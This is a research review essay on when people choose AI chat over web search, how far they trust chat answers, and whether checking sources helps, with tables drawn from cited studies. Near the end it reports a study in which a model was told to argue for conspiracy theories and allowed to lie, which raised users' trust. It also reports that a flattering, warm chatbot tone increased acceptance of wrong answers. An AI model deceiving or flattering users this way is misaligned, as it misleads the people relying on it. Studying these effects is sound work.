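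Brown and Rosala, of the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, watched people choose between AI chatbots and conventional search for real tasks. In *GenAI for Complex Questions, Search for Critical Facts* (2026), they report that people used chat when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted, had several requirements to meet, or needed to combine many sources. People used search when they wanted accuracy, control and sources they trusted.

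In passages quoted in Shaped by AI's *Intent-Based Outcome Specification*, people's requirements were often a budget, a deadline or a location. These are hard to fit into a keyword search. Someone who wants a hotel near the station that costs under $150 and takes dogs can ask for all of that in one chat message, but might need several searches and a lot of cross-checking to find it with a search engine.

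When their goals were vague, both the programmers and Brown and Rosala's participants had trouble finding the right words. The programmers reported going to search to learn those words, while Brown and Rosala's participants went to chat because it didn't require them.

One likely reason is that a vague prompt can waste much more time in programming than in a question about hotels, where it wastes about a minute. Yen and colleagues give the example of asking for a program that collects data from a web page. The model may write one that works but doesn't suit a programmer who also wants to display the data on a website, and the programmer can then spend a long time debugging the wrong approach. The two studies are also two years apart, and chat improved a great deal in between.

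EMARKETER's *AI search carves out a niche for direct answers* reports YouGov polling in which 16% of people who search online choose AI when they have a specific question, while 69% choose a traditional search engine. The share choosing AI is lower for every other purpose. Among Americans who use AI for search, 63% typically use it to answer a question directly, 29% to compare options, and 22% for planning or recommendations. EMARKETER concludes that people use AI mainly for definitive answers and not for open-ended exploration.

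Some of this disagreement may come from how people label questions. A survey respondent would call "Which laptop under $900 is best for editing video?" a specific question, but a researcher watching the same person would call it a task with several requirements.

The evidence that stakes affect the choice is weaker. Brown and Rosala's participants rejected chat when accuracy was critical, but critical facts are often short and listed on an official page, such as a visa rule or a tax deadline. Search may be easier for those whatever the stakes. To separate the effect of stakes from the effect of question type, researchers would have to keep the question the same and vary the stakes, for example by paying some people more for a right answer.

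### Effort

Yang and colleagues asked their 20 students why they used the chat and what they gained from it. Eleven mentioned saving time and energy, eight said it was easier to understand, and three said it let them avoid searching.

Chat does save time on at least some tasks. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, an experiment with early models, researchers randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either a search tool built on a language model or a traditional search engine. People with the language model finished faster, used fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied. This shows that people have a good reason to prefer chat, but because participants didn't choose their tool, we need reports like the students' to know that people act on that reason.

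Effort may also explain part of the confidence effect. Someone who is almost sure of an answer gains little from reading five web pages, so it makes sense to use whatever is quickest. The extra reading is more useful when they are unsure.

Chat is not always less work, though. Six of the eight programmers said they went back to web search when ChatGPT kept returning the same wrong answers and they felt "stuck in the loop". All eight still preferred ChatGPT for fitting a solution into their own code, because it could use their variable names and save them from editing the code themselves. Two worried that this convenience had led them to skip checking and miss errors.

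Time pressure probably makes people more likely to turn to chat. Some students in Capra and Arguello's study used it when they were running out of time, but Yang and colleagues, who allowed twice as long for the task, did not see this.

### Age

Older adults use chat less than younger people in daily life, but in one laboratory study they relied on it more when both chat and search were available.

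*Toward Integrating AI Chat and Search* (He, Spape and colleagues, 2025) compared how 25 younger and 22 older adults gathered evidence about countries' carbon dioxide emissions. One task was to find as many links as possible between the data and real-world events, and the other was to develop a single well-supported hypothesis. The younger group spent more time, entered more queries and opened more web pages on both tasks. The older group relied more on chat, despite being less familiar with it. The two groups did about equally well.

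According to A11y Paradise's summary of the study, a single query box sent queries to both ChatGPT and Google Search, so participants only had to choose which output to read and use. The study therefore leaves out the decision about where to type, which is the step where habit matters most.

Habit would help explain why surveys show the opposite. The consultancy Bain surveyed 1,500 US consumers and found that 76% of baby boomers mostly or always use search engines, compared with 55% of Generation X and 42% of both millennials and Generation Z. Older people may be slower to turn to a chat service but willing to use its answers once they appear, perhaps because reading many web pages is tiring. The 22 older volunteers may also have been unusual, since they had agreed to explore emissions data over a video call. I wouldn't conclude from 47 people that older adults in general prefer chat.

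### Habit and earlier experience

In an earlier study, Moran, Rosala and Brown (2025), also of Nielsen Norman Group, asked nine people in North America and the UK to bring their own research tasks. Many still went to Google by default. Search Engine Land reports that none relied on AI for everything, and that even heavy AI users cross-checked with Google or visited web pages. It names habit as the biggest barrier to using AI, ahead of accuracy or ease of use.

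Habits can change within a single session. Some Regensburg participants noticed on an early question that the chat was good at giving direct answers, and used it more on later ones. The programmers' habits were more developed, but they also had no clear rule for choosing. They said they couldn't predict what each tool would return, so they tried one and moved to the other if it failed.

People have also become more used to chat in general. All 20 of Yang and colleagues' students used it, whereas some of Capra and Arguello's had ignored it in 2023. Yang and colleagues suggest that people are "warming up" to these tools, though the researchers also showed students a video about the chat and designed the interface to encourage its use.

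Using chat may also make people more confident. In both studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people's confidence in themselves and in the AI rose after the task. In the second study, researchers assigned AI advice at random, and the people who got it became more confident in their own answers. If confident people are more willing to use chat alone, a few satisfying answers could lead someone to stop using search, whether or not those answers were right. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by following the same people over several weeks.

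### What people think the system is

Some people choose a tool based on how they think it works. One of the programmers used ChatGPT for problems that many people had already discussed, reasoning that the model's training data would contain enough solutions. Others went to the web for the latest documentation because they expected ChatGPT to be out of date. That expectation was sensible for a model without web access, but someone who still holds it in late 2026 will avoid chat for questions it can now answer by searching the web.

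The interface also affects what people take the system to be. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 people on an online MBA program to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. Participants all saw the same products, but were randomly assigned to see them on a traditional results page, in an AI-written summary or in a simulated chatbot conversation. They then selected the roles that described the system, and the researchers used clustering to sort them into three groups. One group mostly saw the system as a tool, another saw it as an assistant and usually also a tool, and the third saw it as both an advisor and an assistant.

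| Interface | Tool | Assistant | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional results page | 47.8% | 34.8% | 17.4% |
| AI-written summary | 40.8% | 38.3% | 21.7% |
| Simulated chatbot | 20.9% | 47.8% | 31.3% |

(The paper gives no figure for "assistant" on the results page or "tool" for the chatbot, so those two are what remains from 100%. The summary row adds up to slightly more than 100% as published.)

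A chat format makes people more likely to think of the system as an advisor, even when the products are identical. It seems plausible that people would go to an advisor for a recommendation and to a tool for a particular page. But participants didn't choose their interface, so the experiment can't show whether seeing chat as an advisor leads anyone to pick it. They also read a ready-made conversation instead of having one, and they rated the AI summary and the chatbot as equally conversational.

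### Which comes first in real browsing

The studies above all involve small groups, artificial tasks or people describing their own behavior. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) instead uses browsing records to see where chat falls among people's other online activity. Iannelli and Ai have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Scrunch AI, which sells services that help brands become more visible in AI answers. They also withhold the size of their panel as commercially sensitive, which makes their results harder to assess.

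The panel consisted of people in the US and Great Britain who had agreed to let software record their browsing in February 2026. The chat sessions involved ChatGPT, Gemini's own website and a little Perplexity, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode. Iannelli and Ai counted a session as over after 30 minutes without activity. They compared sessions that included chat with the same people's sessions that included search but no chat:

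| Other web activity in the session | Chat sessions | Search sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| On both sides or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

For chat sessions, "other web activity" means any search or ordinary web page. For search sessions, it means ordinary web pages only.

People tend to search before reading web pages and to chat after reading them. They visited ordinary pages after their last search in 60.2% of search sessions and before their first search in 46.7%. In chat sessions, they visited pages before chatting in 45.5% and afterwards in 38.9%. They also searched before chatting in 33.8% of chat sessions and afterwards in 24.4%. Chatting after browsing is only a tendency, since 48% of chat sessions had no recorded web activity before the first message.

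The 34.1% and 19.5% in the table's top row differ by 14.6 points, but Iannelli and Ai report an average difference of 13.0 points within the same person. The 34.1% covers everyone who used chat, while the 19.5% leaves out those who had no search session without chat that month. To compare the same people, the researchers calculated the difference for each person who had both kinds of session, then averaged the results. Among these people, the average share of chat sessions without other web activity must be about 32.5% (19.5 + 13.0). The share was higher among the people left out, which raises the overall figure to 34.1%.

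When Iannelli and Ai repeated the analysis for March 2026, the within-person difference was 13.6 points and the order was again reversed.

The order fits the programmers' account of using search to orient themselves before turning to ChatGPT. But the records don't include what people typed, so an earlier page may be unrelated to the chat, as when someone reads the football results and then asks ChatGPT for a recipe. The reversal still held separately for shopping, news, coding, reference and leisure sites, although the researchers could sort only about a quarter of sessions into these categories.

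A chat session with no other web activity doesn't mean the person was satisfied or had stopped looking, either. They may have continued on a phone app, which the software didn't record, or come back to the question later. Counting every session equally, the share of chat sessions with no other web activity is 46.9% if a session ends after 15 minutes of inactivity, but 29.2% if it ends after an hour. The share also varied from 20.7% in Great Britain to 50.9% in the US, though in both countries it was higher than the share for search.

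## When is trust in a chat answer misplaced?

Trust in chat answers is misplaced when people accept wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones. Accepting an answer without checking it is sensible if the system gets nearly all questions of that kind right, because checking would mostly waste time.

The acceptance gap is a simple measure of whether trust is misplaced. It is the percentage of right answers that people accept minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. The gap is 100 points if people accept every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero if they accept right and wrong answers equally often.

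In this made-up example, three people each ask a chat system the same 100 questions, and it gets 80 right. "Mistakes" are the right answers a person rejects plus the wrong answers they accept.

| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points | 22 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 points | 20 |
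| Cleo | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 points | 62 |

Cleo trusts the system least and does worst. Ana and Ben make about the same number of mistakes, but Ana's mostly come from believing false answers, and Ben's from rejecting good ones.

Suppose the system improves and gets 95 right, and everyone's acceptance rates stay the same. Ana makes about 9 mistakes and Ben still makes 20. Ana is also well calibrated now, though she still accepts nine in ten of the wrong answers. Ben's caution is worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for drug interactions but probably isn't for film trivia.

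### An answer that fits the question

In 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured what people do when a normally reliable tool makes a mistake. In the first experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 90 people imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length with the rear seats folded down. The researchers randomly gave 51 people a search tool built on GPT-3.5 and the rest a conventional search engine.

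On the first four pairs, people with the GPT-3.5 tool chose correctly about 95% of the time and people with the search engine 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers picked because the tool tended to report its cargo space with the seats up. On that pair, 47% of people with the GPT-3.5 tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

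The wrong figure was a real cargo measurement of the right car, and it appeared in a complete, relevant answer that identified a winner. Someone reading a page of specifications would probably have seen both cargo figures and had to work out which one the task required.

The paper's counts are detailed enough to work out an acceptance gap. On the last pair, 24 people ended up with a correct answer from the tool and 27 with an incorrect one, and all 51 chose the vehicle that the answer favored. They accepted 100% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones, so the gap was zero. (The split between the two groups was not random. Most of the people who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the task instructions, and those who reworded them did better.)

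In a second experiment, which used the older GPT-3, 19 participants who saw plain answers asked for the full comparison in one query on two tasks in a row. The tool was right on the first task and wrong on the second, and each time only two of the 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question.

These experiments can't show how often such errors happen, because the researchers chose cases where the tool would fail. Participants also received a flat fee however well they chose, so they had little reason to double-check. Someone spending their own money on a car might be more careful.

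### Fluent explanations of false claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues studied explanations rather than comparing products. They asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool other people.

One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, both of these, or a pair of GPT-3.5 explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The verdicts in the single explanations were right 78% of the time.

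Si and colleagues report how accurate people were when the single explanation was right and when it was wrong. Because every claim is either true or false, someone who is wrong when the explanation is wrong has sided with it. The acceptance gap follows from that:

| What people saw | Agreed with GPT-3.5 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-3.5 when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
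| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

(People who saw only the claim or the passages did not know GPT-3.5's verdict, so their figures show how often they happened to agree with it.)

People who read the explanations were better at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no evidence, but the explanations also swayed them toward wrong verdicts. People who read the passages were better at resisting wrong verdicts, though they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read an explanation.

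Overall, readers of explanations and readers of passages were about equally accurate (74% and 73%), but this result depends on how often the model was right. If people kept the acceptance rates in the table, explanations would lead to more correct judgments than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would be about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, although readers of explanations would still be worse at spotting errors. The acceptance rates might change with a better model, because people could trust it more and its remaining errors could be harder to notice.

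Participants often said that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and took ChatGPT's word for it. One false claim held that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. When the researchers asked for both sides, GPT-3.5 wrote in one explanation that he ranks third and in the other that he ranks fifth, in the same matter-of-fact style. (He ranked fifth.)

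When people who saw only an explanation noticed that it was wrong, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One explanation called a claim false and then confirmed every detail of it. Contradictions like this are easy to catch, but a model that writes more consistently will produce fewer of them.

A conversational format may increase trust beyond the effect of fluent writing. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. A warm tone can also make people agree with wrong answers more often.

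### What an AI label and a few links do to trust

In all these experiments, people who used AI saw different text from people who did not. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same and changed only what surrounded it. They ran the experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US adults recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, although people over 65 were underrepresented.

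Each participant read answers to the same nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews. One group of 814 people saw the answers without links and were told that AI had written them. Another 842 saw the same text laid out as a conventional Google result and were told that AI had not created it. The other four groups saw the AI answers with an added feature, such as links to sources.

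Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five to get a trust score. They also asked how willing people were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows the average difference from the plain AI answer, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
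|---|---|---|
| Present it as a conventional search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Add links to sources | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Explain how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| Show how many users found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Highlight uncertain statements in color | −0.157 | −0.179 |

The AI label lowered trust by only 0.043 points, the difference you would get if one reader in 23 rated the answer a full point lower and everyone else gave the same rating.

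The label's effect on trust may also be due to chance. The main analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as independent, though each person gave nine. Li and Aral ran a second test in which they repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments, and the label's effect on trust was well short of significance (p = 0.272). The label's effect on sharing (p = 0.024) and the effect of links on trust (p = 0.030) remained significant. We can therefore be fairly confident that people were less willing to share an answer they thought AI had written, but not that they trusted it less.

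Two of the nine answers contained errors that Google's system had made on its own. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, and the one about vaccines gave the wrong age range for a booster. The AI label significantly lowered trust only in the inflation answer. Perhaps the label made some readers look more closely and notice the mistake, but it did not significantly lower trust in the vaccine answer, and one significant result out of nine is weak evidence.

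Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust in chat answers even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". They tested this on seven of their study's questions. For each person, they chose three of the seven at random and replaced one link in each answer with a bad one. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could be due to chance.

The test was narrower than the conclusion suggests, because the other links in the answer stayed the same. The bad link was broken in five of the seven answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. The estimate for irrelevant pages is too imprecise to rule out a drop larger than the whole benefit of adding links.

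Most people probably never found out that a link was bad. A broken link looks like a working one until someone opens it, and the group with links made only about one extra click, of any kind, for every three pages they read. So the experiment mainly shows that links reassure people who don't open them, and it doesn't show that people keep trusting an answer after they discover a bad link.

Si and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing that. One group saw an explanation on the same screen as the passages it cited, so they could check it without clicking. They still agreed with 57% of the wrong explanations. People who saw only the explanation agreed with 65%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

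### Why ratings and behavior disagree

Studies in which people actually use chat tend to find more trust in it. *The Decision to Verify* cites one experiment in which ChatGPT users reported more trust than Google users, although ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent, and another in which people with access to AI checked medical answers less. In the Regensburg study, people grew more confident even on the questions where their accuracy fell.

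These results are compatible with Li and Aral's, whose experiment isolates the effect of being told that AI wrote a text. Outside an experiment, people who choose chat over search also get a finished answer instead of links, which could easily raise trust by more than the AI label lowers it.

The tasks differ too. Li and Aral asked people on every page whether the answer was accurate and whether it was biased, which can prompt doubts they might not otherwise have. They also warned participants at the start that some information might be fictitious. Someone choosing a delivery van is thinking about which van to pick, and stopping to doubt the answer makes the task take longer.

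An error also can't lower people's trust if they don't notice it. In the SUV experiment, people using the GPT-3.5 tool and people using the search engine rated their results equally reliable, although more than half of the GPT-3.5 group had just received a wrong answer.

Chat does not always make people more confident. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read chat explanations were less confident than people who read passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong. Despite their lower confidence, they sided with wrong verdicts more often.

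### Answers that people would like to be true

People may also accept an answer without checking it because it agrees with what they already think. The evidence for this is less direct than for the other cues. *The Decision to Verify* cites 2025 work by Elsweiler and colleagues showing that people favor results that confirm their beliefs, and infers that people are less likely to investigate such answers further.

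Prior beliefs can also make people reject good answers. When readers in Si and colleagues' experiment rejected a correct explanation, they most often (46% of cases) relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One person who had toured Alcatraz seemed to remember that inmates could earn time in a music room there, and trusted that memory over ChatGPT's correct explanation that the claim was false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a newer AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. People whose model argued for the theory rated it as more informative and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it.

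The participants started out unsure, so agreement with a firm belief can't explain their higher trust. People may find a conversation more pleasant when their suspicion is taken seriously than when it is disputed. The models were instructed to mislead, so the result doesn't describe ordinary use, but it shows that trust can rise as answers get worse.

### How often current answers are wrong

Recent audits of AI answers have counted several different things as errors:

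| System and date | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, February 2026 | Wrong answer to a factual question | About 9% of answers |
| AI Overviews, February 2026 | Claim without support in the cited text | 33% of claims |
| AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Claim that conflicts with the cited pages | 4.1% of claims |
| AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Claim that the cited pages do not address | 7.0% of claims |
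| OpenAI business recommendations, August 2026 | At least one incorrect claim about the business | About 11% of businesses |

Oumi, a company that builds AI models for checking claims, produced the February figures for the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the test covered 4,326 searches and ran in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews to its Gemini 3 model.

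Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Many everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions, so the 9% figure may not apply to them. Oumi also used AI models to grade the answers, and says it checked only a small sample of their judgments by hand.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides the figures for March and April. It split the summaries from 55,393 trending queries into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. Those pages did not support about 11% of the claims, a third of the share that Oumi found.

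Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, and part from how much of each source the researchers read. Oumi checked claims against the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, so it could count a claim as unsupported even if another part of the same page supported it. Xu and colleagues collected the full page where they could.

A chat answer can be correct even when its sources don't fully support it. About 91% of the February answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, even though accuracy improved.

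This limits what people can achieve by checking links. A user who accepts an answer only if the cited text backs every sentence would reject 56% of the right answers to Oumi's February questions. Even if this rule caught every wrong answer, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers could not exceed 44 points. A user who checked only the sentence that matters would reject fewer right answers.

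Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether those sites supported the claims. A person who sees a well-known health site cited under a sentence, without opening it, therefore learns little about whether the site supports that sentence.

The audits also differ on how credible the sources are. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cited were more credible than the other results on the first page, but Grossman and colleagues found that generative search relied on less credible sources for politically and socially sensitive queries. The teams used different queries, so both findings may be right.

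The 2026 evidence on chat systems that search the web is much weaker. *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Empirank, a vendor, checked 182 businesses that OpenAI's system had recommended. Empirank found 24 incorrect claims but could not confirm another 479, so the real number of errors could be far higher. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of statements were not fully supported by their sources. Those systems are older, and full support is a stricter standard than accuracy.

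### Searching can mislead people too

People often recommend searching the web to check a doubtful claim. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments, all with conventional search. Participants judged recent news articles, and professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to establish which were true. In the first and last experiments, the researchers compared people they told to search with people they didn't. In the other three, each participant judged an article before and after searching.

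Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. It often made them more likely to believe true ones as well. The last column subtracts one effect from the other to show how searching changed the acceptance gap:

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points |
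| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. With searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were not statistically significant, and the changes in the gap were small and went in both directions. Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe whatever they looked up, without making them clearly better at telling true from false. In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

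The fifth experiment suggests why. Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results that people saw and found that belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control who saw which results, but the search terms also support this explanation.

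One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included that phrase returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so it led people back to sites repeating the story. More generally, 77% of searches that reused an article's headline or web address returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches.

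The people who pasted their instructions into the SUV tool had a similar problem. In both cases, the copied wording made a bad answer more likely, and people couldn't see that different wording would have given them a better one.

Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic can't explain why this result differs from Aslett and colleagues', because their fourth experiment also covered COVID-19. But the participants in that experiment judged articles less than three days old, which fact-checkers had had little time to address, and the YouTube viewers already doubted the videos before searching.

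## How do people check chat answers, and does checking help?

Whether people check a chat answer depends much more on their habits than on whether the answer is wrong. Checking corrects fewer errors than one might hope, and people who check sometimes abandon right answers.

In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said they most often check chat answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gives, or seeing what other internet users have said. They rarely ask the chatbot how confident it is or compare several chatbots. They did not check consistently, and were only moderately satisfied with their ability to judge AI answers. But researchers can only find out whether checking works by watching people handle answers whose accuracy the researchers already know.

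### An experiment that logged every page

In a 2025 experiment for *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot used GPT-4.1, could search the web and gave links to its sources. A button next to it opened Google results for the question, without an AI summary. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

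Each person saw right answers to three of the questions and wrong answers to the other three, assigned at random:

| Question | Right answer | Chatbot's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which investment firm committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025? | None | BlackRock |
| Which country has the most forest per person? | Suriname | French Guiana |
| When did a country first recognize internet access as a basic human right? | 2009 | 2000 |
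| Which non-primates were first to recognize themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants |
| Which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity? | Colombia | Venezuela |
| Which single man-eating animal has killed the most people? | The Champawat tigress | The Anopheles mosquito |

The researchers had planned to take all their questions from a public collection that earlier chatbots had gotten wrong, but found that current models could answer most of them. They kept the India question and wrote five more like it. For each wrong answer, they chose the most common misleading answer in web search results. A chatbot that reads the web could realistically make these errors, but anyone who searched was also likely to find the same error.

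### Checking as a habit

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and the other 54 opened them for only some questions.

When the researchers asked how participants had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked answers only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. That is more than twice the number who opened web pages selectively, though some of the 115 may have checked by asking another chatbot or by thinking about what they already knew.

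The researchers used logistic regression to estimate what made people more or less likely to open an ordinary web page. Its coefficients are easier to read as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. (Raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied.)

People were about as likely to open a web page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (odds ratio 1.02, coefficient 0.02, p = .922). The margin of error allows for odds anywhere from about 40% lower to about 65% higher when the chatbot was right, so a modest tendency in either direction is possible. But people did not have a reliable sense of which answers needed checking.

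Trust in chatbots made a much larger difference. In the model, a given person's odds of opening a web page are about 15 times lower if their trust is one standard deviation (1.15 points on a seven-point scale) higher (coefficient −2.72, p < .001). The effect on how often people checked is smaller than those odds suggest, because most people were already nearly certain to check or nearly certain not to. Averaged over everyone, the coefficients imply that people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below the mean) opened web pages for about 75% of questions, and people with fairly high trust for about 37%.

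The researchers describe this as an effect of existing trust, but they measured trust after the questions. By then, people who checked had often seen web pages contradict the chatbot, which was wrong half the time. One participant explained a low opinion of chatbots by saying they "were mostly wrong". Low trust may therefore have been a result of checking as well as a cause.

People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to message the chatbot in the study, with 2.7 times the odds for each standard deviation increase in trust. Asking a chatbot about its own answer may expose a contradiction, but it is a weak test if the chatbot uses the same misleading page again.

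The share of people who never check is probably higher in everyday life than in this experiment. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Those who remained saw a search button on every page.

### How often people ended up right

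The paper's regression coefficients also allow an estimate of how people's final answers compared with the chatbot's. The percentages below are averages over all participants and questions, and could be off by a few points:

| Final answer | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | About 67% | About 29% |
| The chatbot's wrong answer | Not applicable | About 47% |
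| Another wrong answer | About 33% | About 24% |

People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 20 percentage points, but they also rejected about a third of the right ones.

If these estimates are accurate, participants were right on slightly under half of the questions. Someone who accepted every chatbot answer without reading anything else would have been right on exactly half. Participants corrected some of the chatbot's errors but abandoned about as many of its right answers.

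In about a quarter of the cases where the chatbot was wrong, people rejected its answer but chose another wrong one. They were right to doubt the chatbot, but they still had to work out which of the other three options was correct.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions they had got right. They did worst by far on the question about internet access, yet their average confidence on it was 7.47 out of 10, close to the 7.59 for the mirror question. The low score is partly due to the question's ambiguity. The answer marked correct was 2009, when France explicitly recognized internet access as a basic right. But Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, which some sources describe as recognizing a right, so some of the people marked wrong may have read the question differently.

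### Is another AI a better check than web search?

*The Decision to Verify* concludes that consulting other AI sources predicts higher accuracy, while conventional search does not. "AI sources" here means other chatbots, Google's AI summaries and AI Mode. The table shows how the odds of a right answer changed with each standard deviation of extra pages, which is nearly two AI pages or nearly three ordinary ones:

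| Comparison | More AI pages | More ordinary web pages |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | × 1.22 (p = .008) | × 0.97 (p = .663) |
| Only when the chatbot was right | × 1.70 (p = .019) | × 0.87 (p = .430) |
| Only when the chatbot was wrong | × 1.12 (p = .329) | × 1.08 (p = .585) |

The first row supports the paper's conclusion, but the last row matters more to someone trying to avoid errors. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more AI pages were not significantly more accurate, and AI and ordinary pages had almost the same estimated effect. The clearest benefit came when the chatbot was right, perhaps because a second AI source reassured people who might otherwise have changed their answer.

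The experiment can't rule out that a second AI corrects errors, because it has too little evidence on the cases in which people most need help. The margin of error in the last row runs from a 10% fall in the odds to a rise of nearly 40%, a range that includes the overall estimate. The difference between the AI effects in the second and third rows could also be due to chance (p is about 0.10).

People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate than those who opened fewer (odds × 1.34, p < .001). But a given person was no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual (odds × 1.00, p = .978).

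The same person did no better when they consulted other AIs more, which suggests that people who use several AI sources differ in some other way, perhaps by being more careful or more skilled. But people may also open extra pages when they find a question hard, which would hide a real benefit. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to consult a second AI or not.

Web search has a similar problem. People who were struggling probably opened more pages, and the study's questions were ones on which the web itself is misleading. For example, Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries ranks Venezuela above Colombia. A web search would expose a chatbot's invented court case much more easily. The study therefore shows that searching helped little against errors that came from the web. These may be a growing share of errors now that chatbots search before they answer.

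The researchers suggest that people also searched too shallowly. The chatbot's answer came first, so a single page that agreed with it may have seemed like enough confirmation. Participants' most common reason for choosing an answer was that sources agreed, which fits this explanation. The Regensburg study found something similar: people mostly judged sources quickly, and those who checked were no more likely to be right. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne did not vary which source came first or record what people read on each page, so this explanation is untested.

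### Does a friendly tone make people accept more errors?

Half of the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of accepting it from the warm chatbot as from the neutral one (coefficient 0.72, p = .030). Averaged over participants, this corresponds to accepting roughly 51% of wrong answers instead of 41%.

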